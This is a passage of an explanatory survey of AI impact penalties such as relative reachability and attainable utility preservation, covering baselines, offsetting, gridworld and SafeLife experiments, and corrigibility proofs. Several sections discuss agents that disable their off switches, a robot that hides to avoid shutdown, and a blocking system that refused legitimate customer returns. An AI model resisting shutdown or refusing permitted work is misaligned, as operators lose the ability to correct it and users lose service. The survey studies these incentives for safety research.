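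But ignoring reversible changes has drawbacks. Undiscounted relative reachability doesn't distinguish saving a vase from withholding someone's dinner, since the agent could reverse either. In the 2018 Sushi experiment, agents occasionally pushed the dish off the belt by accident and then had no reason to put it back. The measure also stops protecting the vase after the time when it would have broken. From then on, the agent gains nothing by smashing the vase, but the penalty gives it no reason to go around the vase if it is in the way.

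The stepwise baseline, combined with discounting, helps with both problems. Smashing the saved vase now incurs a penalty, because the vase is whole in the baseline. Taking the sushi incurs a small penalty, because the state in which the person has eaten it becomes harder to reach. Taking the vase off the belt also incurs a small penalty, but the reward of 50 can easily outweigh it. The agent incurs that penalty only once, when it acts, and can't cancel it by returning the vase to the belt.

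### What the calculation requires

To calculate relative reachability exactly, an agent needs to know how reachable every state is from every other. Twenty vases, each either intact or broken, have 1,048,576 possible states and more than a trillion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states and training policies to reach them. The choice of states would then determine which losses are penalized. An agent that is still learning about its environment incurs no penalty for losing access to states it hasn't discovered.

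In a large environment, an agent may never be able to return to exactly the same state, so the paper offers a version of reachability that gives partial credit for similar states. A state at distance δ from the target gets credit of e^(−δ), which is about 0.90 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.05 at a distance of 3. The designers have to choose the distance measure, which was also a problem in the 2017 proposals. If the measure depends mostly on where matter is, shards in the right place may count as almost a whole vase.

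The inaction baseline also requires a simulator to predict what would have happened without the agent, and the stepwise baseline needs one for its rollouts. In the experiments, the researchers computed the penalties with complete knowledge of the gridworlds. In slides for a talk, Krakovna (2019) listed as open questions how to define inaction outside toy environments and how to handle more complex environments. She also asked whether measuring side effects was useful, or whether agents could instead learn to avoid them under human supervision. The 2018 paper had favored a penalty because it is hard to guarantee that what an agent learns from supervision in some situations will carry over to others.

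Finally, reachability assumes that the agent will follow the best possible policy, but a real agent may fail to undo a change even when a way to do so exists. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, had twelve language models take over just after an agent had made a mistake, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. For 57 of the mistakes, the researchers had already carried out a fix successfully. For 12 of those 57, no model ever managed a correction, even with instructions for repairing the damage. An undiscounted reachability penalty would not penalize such mistakes, because the previous state is still reachable in principle.

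Other recent work on agents that use software tools checks whether individual actions can be reversed, rather than applying a penalty averaged over states. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) blocked tool calls that changed data unless a hand-written set of rules provided an adequate way to undo them. In tests of six models on simulated customer service in three domains, the average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. For one model on airline tasks, blocking nearly every change raised the reward about as much as the full system did, so the search for a way to undo each action may have contributed nothing. In retail, the system often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have wanted, much as a ban on irreversible actions would prevent an agent from making an omelette. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorted 536 tools into five levels of reversibility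 and tested undo procedures on scripted changes to files and databases. When someone else had edited a file after the change, restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit every time, just as returning to a starting-state baseline would undo what other people had done since.

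## Attainable utility preservation: penalizing changes in what the agent could achieve

Relative reachability counts the states that an agent can no longer reach. Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), instead measures how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions. The agent never has to pursue them, but it incurs a penalty whenever an action changes this ability.

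Turner and colleagues describe writing a reward function as a repeated game. The designers write a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct it when they notice a mistake. A correction solves the problem if a factory robot drives to the wrong place, but it comes too late if the robot breaks an expensive machine and can no longer do what the designers wanted. The agent should therefore stay able to do well under the correct reward function, even though nobody has written it yet.

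AUP's proponents expect it to preserve an agent's ability to pursue the correct goal because abilities tend to rise and fall together. Someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, and spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean factory floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the correct one, even if it isn't among them.

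### The penalty and its scale

For an action a in state s, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ over auxiliary functions i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s under auxiliary function i. The penalty always compares the agent's action with a no-op in its current state. This is the stepwise inaction baseline, so doing nothing never incurs a penalty.

Auxiliary values can be of any size, so the method divides the penalty by the total value of doing nothing:

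scale(s) = Σ over auxiliary functions i of Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The agent then receives

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Suppose the no-op has a value of 10 under one auxiliary function and 6 under another, while an action has values of 7 and 8. The penalty is |7 − 10| + |8 − 6| = 5, and the scale is 10 + 6 = 16. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the deduction is 0.67 × 5/16, or about 0.21. The agent takes the action if doing so improves its task score by more than 0.21. Without the absolute value signs, the gain of 2 would cancel most of the loss of 3, and the deduction would be only 0.04.

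Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 doesn't change the goals the rewards represent. The penalty becomes 500 and the scale 1,600, so the deduction stays at 0.21. Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the goals either, but it changes the deduction. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 10 to every value. The penalty stays at 5, but the scale rises from 16 to 36, and the deduction falls to about 0.09. Designers can avoid this by dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead of by the scale, since the extra 10 cancels out of any penalty.

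The scale also sets the deduction for losing all attainable utility. If an action ends the simulation, all the auxiliary values drop to zero, so the penalty equals the scale and the deduction is exactly λ.

### What random goals can detect

In the gridworld experiments, each auxiliary function assigned every state a random reward between 0 and 1. These functions contain no information about vases or people, but they can still register damage. A calculation that is not in the paper illustrates why.

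In the room with three vases that nobody can repair, if delays hardly matter, an agent pursuing a random goal goes to the best state it can reach and stays there. If the goal gives each state a random value between 0 and 1, the best of n reachable states has an average value of n/(n + 1), so an agent with fewer reachable states does worse on average.

| Vases broken by one action | States still reachable | Average best reward | Fall |
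|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 44% |

Breaking one vase lowers the value of a function only if its best state is among the four lost, which has a probability of 1/2. The chance that no function loses value is 1 in 32 with five functions and about 1 in a billion with thirty.

However, the fall shrinks as the environment grows. With twenty vases, breaking one again halves the number of reachable states, from 1,048,576 to 524,288. But the best of half a million random numbers is almost as high as the best of a million, so the average falls by only about a millionth. Discounting can make the loss larger, because states the agent can reach soon then matter more, but completely random goals still look like a poor choice for a large environment.

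Turner and colleagues suggest using goals related to the agent's work as auxiliary functions. A robot could first learn to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. Its designers could later give it a more ambitious job and use the three earlier goals as the auxiliary functions. The robot would incur a penalty for damaging vases, making a mess or breaking the equipment, without anyone having to list these harms.

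### Why gains count

The penalty applies to gains because people need to stay able to correct the agent, even though nobody minds if the agent becomes better at the correct task. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that predicts its own shutdown and could avoid it by hiding.

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary reward functions. If it does nothing, it collects a reward of 1 under each before its operators switch it off. If it hides, it collects 10 under the first and 6 under the second. Neither value falls, so a penalty that counts only losses is zero. If gains count too, the penalty is 9 + 5 = 14 and the scale is 2. At λ = 0.67 the deduction is 0.67 × 14/2 ≈ 4.7, which outweighs a task reward of 1.

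The same formula discourages the robot from switching itself off when nobody else is going to. Its auxiliary values would drop from 10 and 6 to nearly zero, and the deduction would be close to 0.67. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that develops AUP, pursues both limited impact and agents that don't seek power of their own accord.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the argument in a gridworld designed by Turner and colleagues. The agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when it counted gains too. This was true for both relative reachability and AUP's auxiliary values. Agents with the unreachability penalty also left the switch alone, presumably because an agent that has disabled the switch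 can't reach the baseline state, in which the agent is shut off.

The pattern did not hold in the shutdown test from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Whether counting gains keeps the agent from disabling its off switch therefore depends partly on how the simulation represents shutdown.

Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting gains can interfere with desirable changes more than counting losses does. A robot that tidies a warehouse makes nearly every later job easier, so nearly every auxiliary function penalizes it. Counting gains also brings back offsetting under the inaction baseline. In the Vase environment, even agents with undiscounted relative reachability put the rescued vase back on the belt when gains counted. A designer who wants to count gains therefore also needs the stepwise baseline.

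Some later work has returned to penalizing only losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) measures losses against the stepwise inaction baseline and averages them across several value functions, because the aim is to punish only actions with negative effects. Turner and colleagues' argument implies that such a penalty would give an agent no reason to accept shutdown.

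### Effects that take more than one step

The formula compares the value of taking an action with the value of a single no-op. Both values are calculated as if the agent pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can from the next step on. If the agent could take the same action one step later, the two values are nearly equal, and the penalty is close to zero however important the action is.

In Turner and colleagues' example, an agent shuts off unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. After a no-op, the agent can best pursue the auxiliary goal by disabling the switch on the next step. Turner and colleagues calculate the value of this as γ/(1 − γ) = 249, so the penalty is 1. (It may even be zero, since an agent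 that waits one step and then disables the switch is never off.) A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 250.

Comparing inaction rollouts solves this. After a few no-ops, the agent is still on in one rollout and off in the other, so the penalty is large. Unlike rollouts, the single-step version doesn't need a model of the environment, because the agent can learn all the values from experience.

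### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five small environments. Four came from earlier work, and they designed the off-switch environment, Correction, themselves.

| Environment | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach a goal square | Pushing a crate into a corner for good |
| Damage | Reach a goal square | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
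| Correction | Reach a goal square | Disabling the off switch |
| Offset | Push a vase off a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt |
| Interference | Reach a goal square | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

An agent earned a reward of 1 for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 from its performance score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw that score. In Correction, an agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is that it shuts off with the task unfinished.

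For each trial, the researchers drew a new set of random auxiliary functions, 30 by default. The single-step agent, which they call model-free AUP, learned by tabular Q-learning, exploring at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly following its best estimates for another 2,000. The other agents with penalties had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. Those that used auxiliary functions relied on the values the single-step agent had learned for them.

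Full AUP used the stepwise inaction baseline, counted both gains and losses, and compared rollouts. Three variants each changed one choice. The first used the starting-state baseline, the second used the inaction baseline, and the third counted only losses. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline, counted only losses, and discounted later states. The standard agent had no penalty.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
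|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model-free AUP | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Standard | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

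The standard agent passed Offset and Interference, so when another agent fails either test, its penalty is the cause. The choice of baseline caused both failures. AUP with the inaction baseline rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back. AUP with the starting-state baseline went out of its way to stop the pallet. Full AUP used the same auxiliary functions and did neither.

In Options, the single-step agent needed only five auxiliary functions. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that values under different goals are correlated. Otherwise, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random functions before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The best discount factor γ in Options was about 0.996. When γ was low, the auxiliary values depended heavily on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even moving a square incurred a substantial penalty.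 When γ was very close to 1, the values took longer to learn and performance fell.

Relative reachability failed Correction and Offset. The decreases-only version of AUP also failed Correction, and the inaction version of AUP also failed Offset, so Turner and colleagues attribute both failures to choices that designers could change. They expect relative reachability would pass all five environments if it used the stepwise baseline and also counted gains.

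Krakovna and colleagues' experiments support most of that prediction. With those choices, relative reachability passed Sushi, Vase and Box, which resemble Interference, Offset and Options. The experiments produced no stepwise results for the off switch, because their rollout calculation assumed a deterministic environment. But relative reachability passed that test with the inaction baseline when it counted gains. In these small environments, the baseline and the treatment of gains seem to matter more than whether the penalty is based on states or goals. AUP's practical advantage is that the agent learns values for a handful of functions, whereas exact relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states.

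The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, the agent with this baseline disabled its off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found that every penalty with this baseline kept the agent from doing so, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. The penalty weights may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues' agent left the switch alone only when the weight, λ, was above 1, while Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight weights, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty. Their formulas also scale the penalty differently, so the weights aren't directly comparable.

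### What will happen and what the agent could do

Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed judging impact with a large set of utility functions. Their 2017 importance measure compares the value the AI expects for each function if its start signal got through with the value it expects if the signal didn't, and takes the largest difference. These expectations are based on what the AI is actually going to do. AUP also uses many functions, but it measures how well the agent could do if it pursued each one.

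Suppose an AI paints a green bench pink and keeps a can of green paint. If one utility function depends only on the bench's color, the importance measure counts the repainting as heavily as killing everyone. AUP penalizes it only slightly, because the AI could soon make the bench green again.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) proved a general limit of this kind in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. If an agent can get from each of two states to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then the values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.97, a change that takes the agent at most four steps to make and at most four to reverse alters any value by at most about 3.8, while an irreversible change could alter it by as much as 33.

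The opposite happens if the AI gets the keys to a power station and never uses them. A function that is 1 when the city is dark has an expected value of 0 with or without the AI, so the importance measure doesn't change. But the AI could now black out the city if it pursued that goal, so AUP penalizes it as soon as it takes the keys.

AUP can also miss effects that the importance measure would catch, because it sums the changes across auxiliary functions, whereas the 2017 measure takes the largest. Suppose thirty auxiliary functions each have a no-op value of 10, and an action makes one function's goal impossible without affecting the others. The deduction is 0.67 × 10/300, or about 0.02. A harm that matters under only one function therefore incurs little penalty unless the designers choose only a few functions.

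The penalty can also miss a gamble. Suppose an action is equally likely to raise an auxiliary value from 5 to 9 or lower it to 1. The average is still 5, so the action incurs no penalty, and if the gamble is lost, the stepwise baseline for later actions already includes the loss. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula keeps such gains and losses from canceling out by comparing expected values given various facts about the world, and AUP has no equivalent. But to escape the penalty completely, a gamble would have to balance under every auxiliary function, which is less likely the more functions there are.

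The choice of functions also differs. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the set to include everything people might care about. Turner and colleagues hoped the set wouldn't need to include anything people care about, because serious damage would make almost any goal harder to achieve.

### One random goal in a larger world

The five gridworlds have dozens of states, and each contains one kind of side effect. SafeLife is a harder test, based on the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. In that game, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, the number of its live neighbors determines whether it changes, and small disturbances can spread chaotically. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley presented the benchmark in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), where they described relative reachability and AUP as promising but in need of further research before anyone could apply them to environments with large, changing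 state spaces.

Turner and colleagues applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks the following year. The agent moves around a grid, sees the 25-by-25 block of cells around it, and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It earns rewards for creating gray cells in marked places or for removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect the reward, so an agent that maximizes reward has no reason to leave them alone.

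The researchers scored side effects by using the earth mover's distance to compare the green cells at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. A score of 0 is perfect, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

A random reward for every state would have been extremely hard to learn in a world with billions of states, so the researchers generated an auxiliary reward automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps to collect images of the grid. A neural network then learned to compress each image into a single number from which it could reconstruct the image as accurately as possible. That number became the only auxiliary reward, though nobody had chosen it to reflect anything about green cells.

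The agent spent the next million steps learning the auxiliary values. For the final 3.9 million, it trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty used the single-step formula without the scale. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), with no penalty.

| Task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, as a share of PPO's |
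|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | Lower | 63% |
| Create gray cells while yellow ones appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

The researchers also tried a penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. On two of the three tasks without randomly appearing cells, it prevented more side effects than AUP, and on the third both did well. In those tasks, change from the starting state is closely related to damage to green cells. But the agent with this penalty earned less reward than AUP on all three, partly because the penalty for moving a crate was the same as for making a permanent change. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

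AUP's higher rewards on two tasks were unexpected, since a penalty should, if anything, make a task harder. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn, as a well-chosen intermediate reward can. They found this surprising because such rewards usually require knowledge of the task, and the AUP penalty was generic. If they are right, some of the improvement came from faster learning rather than better choices about side effects.

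They also had no firm explanation for why a single auxiliary function worked so well. Their best guess was that destroying patterns lowers the best achievable value under most reward functions, so one function is enough to detect it. If so, adding more functions should do no harm, but agents with four or eight did worse than agents with one. In the gridworlds, more functions had reduced side effects.

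How the researchers produced the auxiliary function also mattered. They replaced the trained network with a random formula applied to a reduced image of the grid. When yellow cells appeared at random, this version earned as much reward as AUP and had 48% fewer side effects than PPO. On the other tasks, it reduced side effects only slightly.

The size of the benefit varied with the levels. In the main experiment, each agent trained and was tested on the same set of eight levels. In separate runs on the first task, the same settings produced 98% of PPO's reward with just over half of its side effects, compared with 28% of its side effects in the main experiment. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but even the worst version of AUP had fewer than PPO for every number tested. When every episode took place on a new level, a version that compressed each image into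 16 numbers still reduced side effects substantially without reducing the reward.

None of the four tasks tested whether an agent would accept shutdown, and the single-step formula had already failed the gridworld version of that test. Turner and colleagues also point out that the agent can do damage while it is still learning. The penalty doesn't cover effects so far from the agent that they leave its auxiliary values unchanged. A SafeLife agent damages cells right next to it, but an AI that trades shares or sends emails might do harm in places it never needs for any of its auxiliary goals.

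### AUP as one of five ranked terms

In all these experiments, the penalty competes directly with the task reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead gives a version of AUP a fixed place in a ranking. An agent is corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction by people. Nayebi's agent has five separate utility functions with decreasing weights:

1. waiting for human approval
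2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. keeping its impact low
5. doing its task

In the simplest setting, the agent chooses among acting at once, which disables its off switch, waiting for a person to approve or stop the action, and switching itself off. It can't observe everything, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world. The impact penalty is

(1/k) · Σ over auxiliary utilities i of |E[uᵢ before] − E[uᵢ after]|

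where k is the number of auxiliary utilities and E is an expected value over the states that the agent considers possible. Suppose one utility is 1 when the power supply works and another is 1 when a vase is whole. If an action doesn't affect the power supply but lowers the chance that the vase is whole from 0.8 to 0.2, the penalty is (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3.

Although Nayebi presents this as an extension of AUP, the formula compares expected values, much like the 2017 importance measure, and doesn't include how well the agent could pursue each utility. It measures an ability only if the designers write that ability into a utility function, as in Nayebi's example of a utility that is 1 in states where a command to switch off would work. The baseline also differs, because Nayebi defines doing nothing as leaving the world exactly as it is. In a changing environment, the penalty would therefore include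 changes that were going to happen anyway.

The same off-switch utility is also the second of the five terms. Turner and colleagues had relied on random goals to protect the off switch indirectly, since an agent that stays on can pursue almost any goal more easily. In Nayebi's design, any change in whether the switch works lowers a term that ranks above both impact and the task.

Nayebi proves that if the gaps between the weights are large enough, an optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth and keeps its impact penalty at zero. It pursues its task only within those limits. For the impact term, this means the penalty for the smallest impact that counts must exceed anything the agent could gain on the task. The penalty then works like a prohibition, so if one of the auxiliary utilities covered eggs, the agent would never make an omelette, however high the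 reward.

A real agent would have to learn the five utilities and would make mistakes, so Nayebi also bounds the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has an impact that counts. In the one-step setting, that chance is at most the total error multiplied by 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃, where the three Δs are safety margins that designers set through the weights. With margins of 2 and a total error of 0.03, it is at most 4.5%. A similar result holds over many steps if any agents the first one creates inherit the same utilities.

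The proofs don't depend on a particular set of auxiliary utilities, so they guarantee low impact only as measured by the chosen set. For language models, Nayebi suggests estimating the penalty from distances between a model's internal representations, and writes that this works for conversations of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Agents that use tools for hours would need richer training data. Nayebi was still extending the impact term to robots and programming, where the agent has far more possible actions to compare.

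## When an agent should undo its own effects

The stepwise inaction baseline did well in both sets of gridworld experiments, partly because it removes every incentive to offset. In July 2020, Krakovna argued that some of those incentives are worth keeping in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, which she posted on LessWrong under the name Vika. She gave two examples in which an agent ought to undo something it has done.

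### The open door and the red light

In the first example, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. The post mentions strangers who might come in if the door stays open. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), the wind knocks over a vase instead. The agent could prevent this by closing the door behind it.

With inaction rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks if the agent opens the door and then does nothing, but stays whole if the agent never opens it. The rollout assumes that the agent does nothing afterwards, so the penalty is the same even if the agent is about to close the door. At the next step, the stepwise baseline starts from an open door. The vase breaks in that baseline too, so walking away adds no penalty.

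Suppose reaching the shop earns a reward of 1, closing the door reduces that reward by 0.1 because it takes time, and λ is 0.5. A broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, nothing else counts, and the inaction baseline penalizes the breakage only once.

| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, counting only losses | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Stepwise inaction, counting gains too | 0.5 | −0.1 |
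| Inaction | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives the 0.5 penalty for opening the door, and nothing it does later removes it. If the penalty also counts gains, as in AUP, closing the door adds a second penalty, because it saves a vase that would have broken in the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the agent stays home with the door shut and the vase doesn't break, so the agent has a reason to keep the vase whole after it has opened the door.

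In the second example, an agent drives along a straight road and receives a reward at the far end. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light, so a no-op now means running the pedestrian over. With the rollout, the agent incurs the penalty for this collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is the default outcome and carries no further penalty, while Krakovna expects that braking probably would be penalized. Under the inaction baseline, the car never set off and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to stop at the light.

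Armstrong commented that the example showed a need for more information about meaning, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon that flies off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should give more weight to hitting the pedestrian, which removes more options than startling a pigeon. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, asked whether counting options could settle a choice between driving over one person, several pigeons or several cats. Krakovna agreed that impact measures would probably need some information about what people value, though she hoped agents could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

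Lindner and colleagues object to the rollouts themselves. An agent that jumps can plan its landing, but a rollout in which it does nothing after take-off omits the landing. They suggest that the rollout could follow the agent's own policy instead. An agent that planned to close the door would then incur no penalty for opening it and would score 0.9. But once outside, it could score 0.1 more by abandoning the plan, since the penalty for opening the door has already been calculated. In the comments, Armstrong complained more generally that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time.

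### Which effects belong to the task

The stepwise baseline includes everything the agent has done so far, so the factory robot leaves its finished car alone, but the shopper also leaves the door open. Under the inaction baseline, which assumes the agent never acted, the shopper closes the door, but the robot dismantles the car. Krakovna describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding unwanted offsetting. The starting-state baseline avoids the trade-off but encourages interference.

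Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect is the goal of the task or only a means to it. An agent that opens a door to get to the shop should close it afterwards, but one that takes a vase off a conveyor belt to keep it whole should not put it back. More generally, Lindner and colleagues consider undoing effects, or offsetting, desirable for states that are instrumental to the task and undesirable for the consequences of completing it.

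The distinction is harder to draw for larger tasks. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna and the host, Daniel Filan, discussed an agent that causes pollution while building a nuclear power plant. People would want it to clean up the pollution. If an agent finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do things they otherwise wouldn't have, and nobody wants the agent to undo those effects. An impact penalty counts both the pollution and the effects of the cure as differences from a world without the agent's work.

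Naiff and Goel suggest time as a rough guide. If the agent chooses a plan for a short period and compares it with doing nothing for the same period, it has a reason to close the door before the period ends, but not to reverse what it did last year. They think a little unwanted offsetting within a short period might be tolerable, whereas undoing old changes could cause severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on them. However, an effect that takes longer than the period to appear goes unpenalized.

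### Paying only while the task stays done

Krakovna's main proposal was to return to the inaction baseline, allow offsetting in general, and let the task reward protect the wanted effects. She thought it reasonable to rely on the reward for this because deciding what counts as a completed task is part of specifying the task, even though she didn't expect designers to list everything an agent should leave alone.

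The one-off reward in the conveyor-belt experiments worked badly because the agent kept it even if the vase later broke. Krakovna recalled on the AXRP podcast that in her first version of the environment, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back to collect the reward again. She fixed this by arranging the belt so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. She later came to see the whole problem as one of poor reward design, and proposed rewarding the agent at every step on which the vase is intact.

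Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, λ is 0.5, and the vase breaks at step 5 if the agent does nothing. From step 5 on, a whole vase counts as a deviation of 1 at each step. If the agent takes the vase off the belt and puts it back, it breaks at step 7. Without discounting, the scores are:

| Reward | Do nothing | Save the vase and keep it | Save it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, paid once for taking it off | 0 | 2 | 9 |
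| 1 for each step it is whole | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.5 for each step it is whole | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.4 for each step it is whole | 1.6 | 0 | 1.4 |

With a single reward, keeping the vase incurs a penalty of 0.5 on each of 16 steps, so the agent scores 10 − 8 = 2. Putting it back limits the penalty to two steps, and the agent scores 9. With a reward for every step the vase is whole, each such step after step four adds the reward and subtracts 0.5. Offsetting therefore no longer raises the agent's score when the reward per step exceeds λ times the deviation. Below that threshold, the agent scores highest by letting the vase fall in the first place.

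The threshold depends on the deviation measure. Discounted relative reachability gave a saved vase a deviation of only about 0.09 in the earlier three-state example, so a reward of 0.05 per step would be enough. Raising λ to prevent other side effects also raises the threshold, so the designers would have to increase the reward to match.

Lindner and colleagues have three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to accept other damage to keep the task done. In the example, an agent that earns 1 per step still profits from guarding the vase if doing so adds almost one more unit of deviation at every step, perhaps by locking the family out of the room. Second, some tasks have no completed state, because the reward builds up as the agent works. Third, an agent that continues to earn rewards has a reason to avoid shutdown. If its operators switch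 it off after step 10, it misses ten more steps worth 0.5 each.

The remedy also protects only the effects the reward covers. A reward for each day a cancer cure exists wouldn't stop Yudkowsky's AI from killing people to restore the death rate. Filan raised the same difficulty on AXRP, asking how anyone could write all the good consequences of a useful invention into the agent's reward. Krakovna wasn't sure this was feasible and thought the penalty might need information about human preferences.

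### Restarting the baseline at each reward

For cases where designers can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. When the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its payment, the baseline restarts and assumes the agent does nothing from then on. The vase stays whole in this new baseline, so putting it back on the belt would deviate from it. The shopper receives no reward until it reaches the shop, so its baseline is still the house with the door shut, and it still has a reason to close the door.

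This works only if rewards are rare. Designers often add small rewards for progress to help an agent learn. If the shopper earned one for each step toward the shop, the baseline would restart just after the shopper went through the door, and the open door would become the default. With a reward at every step, the baseline would be very close to the stepwise baseline.

Restarting the baseline can also hide delayed effects. If the agent reaches the shop before the wind reaches the vase, the baseline restarts with the door open and the vase about to fall. Krakovna therefore kept inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. The agent is penalized then for damage still to come, but afterwards it has no reason to prevent it. On AXRP she called the idea "a bit hacky".

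Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The penalty would discourage the agent from interfering with anything the completed task causes, but let it undo everything else. The agent could close the front door it opened on the way to the shop, but it shouldn't break the vase after taking it off the belt, because the vase is whole as a result of the task. The rule would also protect the cancer patients. However, completing a power plant leads to pollution as well as electricity once the plant is running, so the rule would discourage the agent from cleaning up the pollution. The proposal also needs a causal graph and a clear goal state. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is still unsolved.

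### When doing nothing means a crash

All these remedies still define the baseline by what happens if the agent does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had pointed out in the relative reachability paper that this can be a bad baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at almost any moment leads to a crash. The agent could spill coffee all over the car without a penalty, because the coffee would spill in the crash too.

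If the penalty counts gains, it may even favor the crash, because preventing a worse accident incurs a larger penalty. Suppose finishing the drive earns 1, λ is 0.5, each death prevented counts as a deviation of 1, and the agent has to steer around one bend. Crashing scores 0. If the crash would kill one person, steering scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it would kill three, steering scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent does better to crash.

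Starting the baseline earlier helps if the car was parked when the agent took over. Lindner and colleagues note that it doesn't help if a person handed over the controls on a highway, because doing nothing from that moment also ends in a crash.

Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road as a better default than a no-op, but that default wouldn't help a cooking robot. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner made the more general suggestion that designers train a "dumber" policy than the agent's and use what it would do next as the stepwise baseline. If that policy keeps to the road and stops at red lights, spilling the coffee and hitting the pedestrian both count as deviations. If it closes doors behind it, leaving the door open also counts as one.

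But this makes the baseline a standard of acceptable behavior, which somebody has to supply. Krakovna told another commenter that a baseline should represent what happens by default, to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. She added that specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment. Lindner and colleagues similarly say that safe policies designed by experts take time to produce and aren't always feasible. They describe safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

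Another substitute is to hand over to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. On the winding road, the agent is then compared with a human driver, so spilled coffee counts again. This comparison requires a person who could take over and a prediction of what that person would do.

The paper's own baseline is the world in which nobody deploys the agent, modeled with a separate set of transition probabilities instead of a no-op. People continue to act in this world, and usually improve it. In a worked gridworld example, the baseline has a value of about 7.8, compared with 4.1 if the world stayed as it was at the start. The difference comes from what people do next, so an agent that froze everything in place would leave them worse off than no agent. The paper uses the baseline's value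 to define how bad an outcome is, not as part of a penalty.

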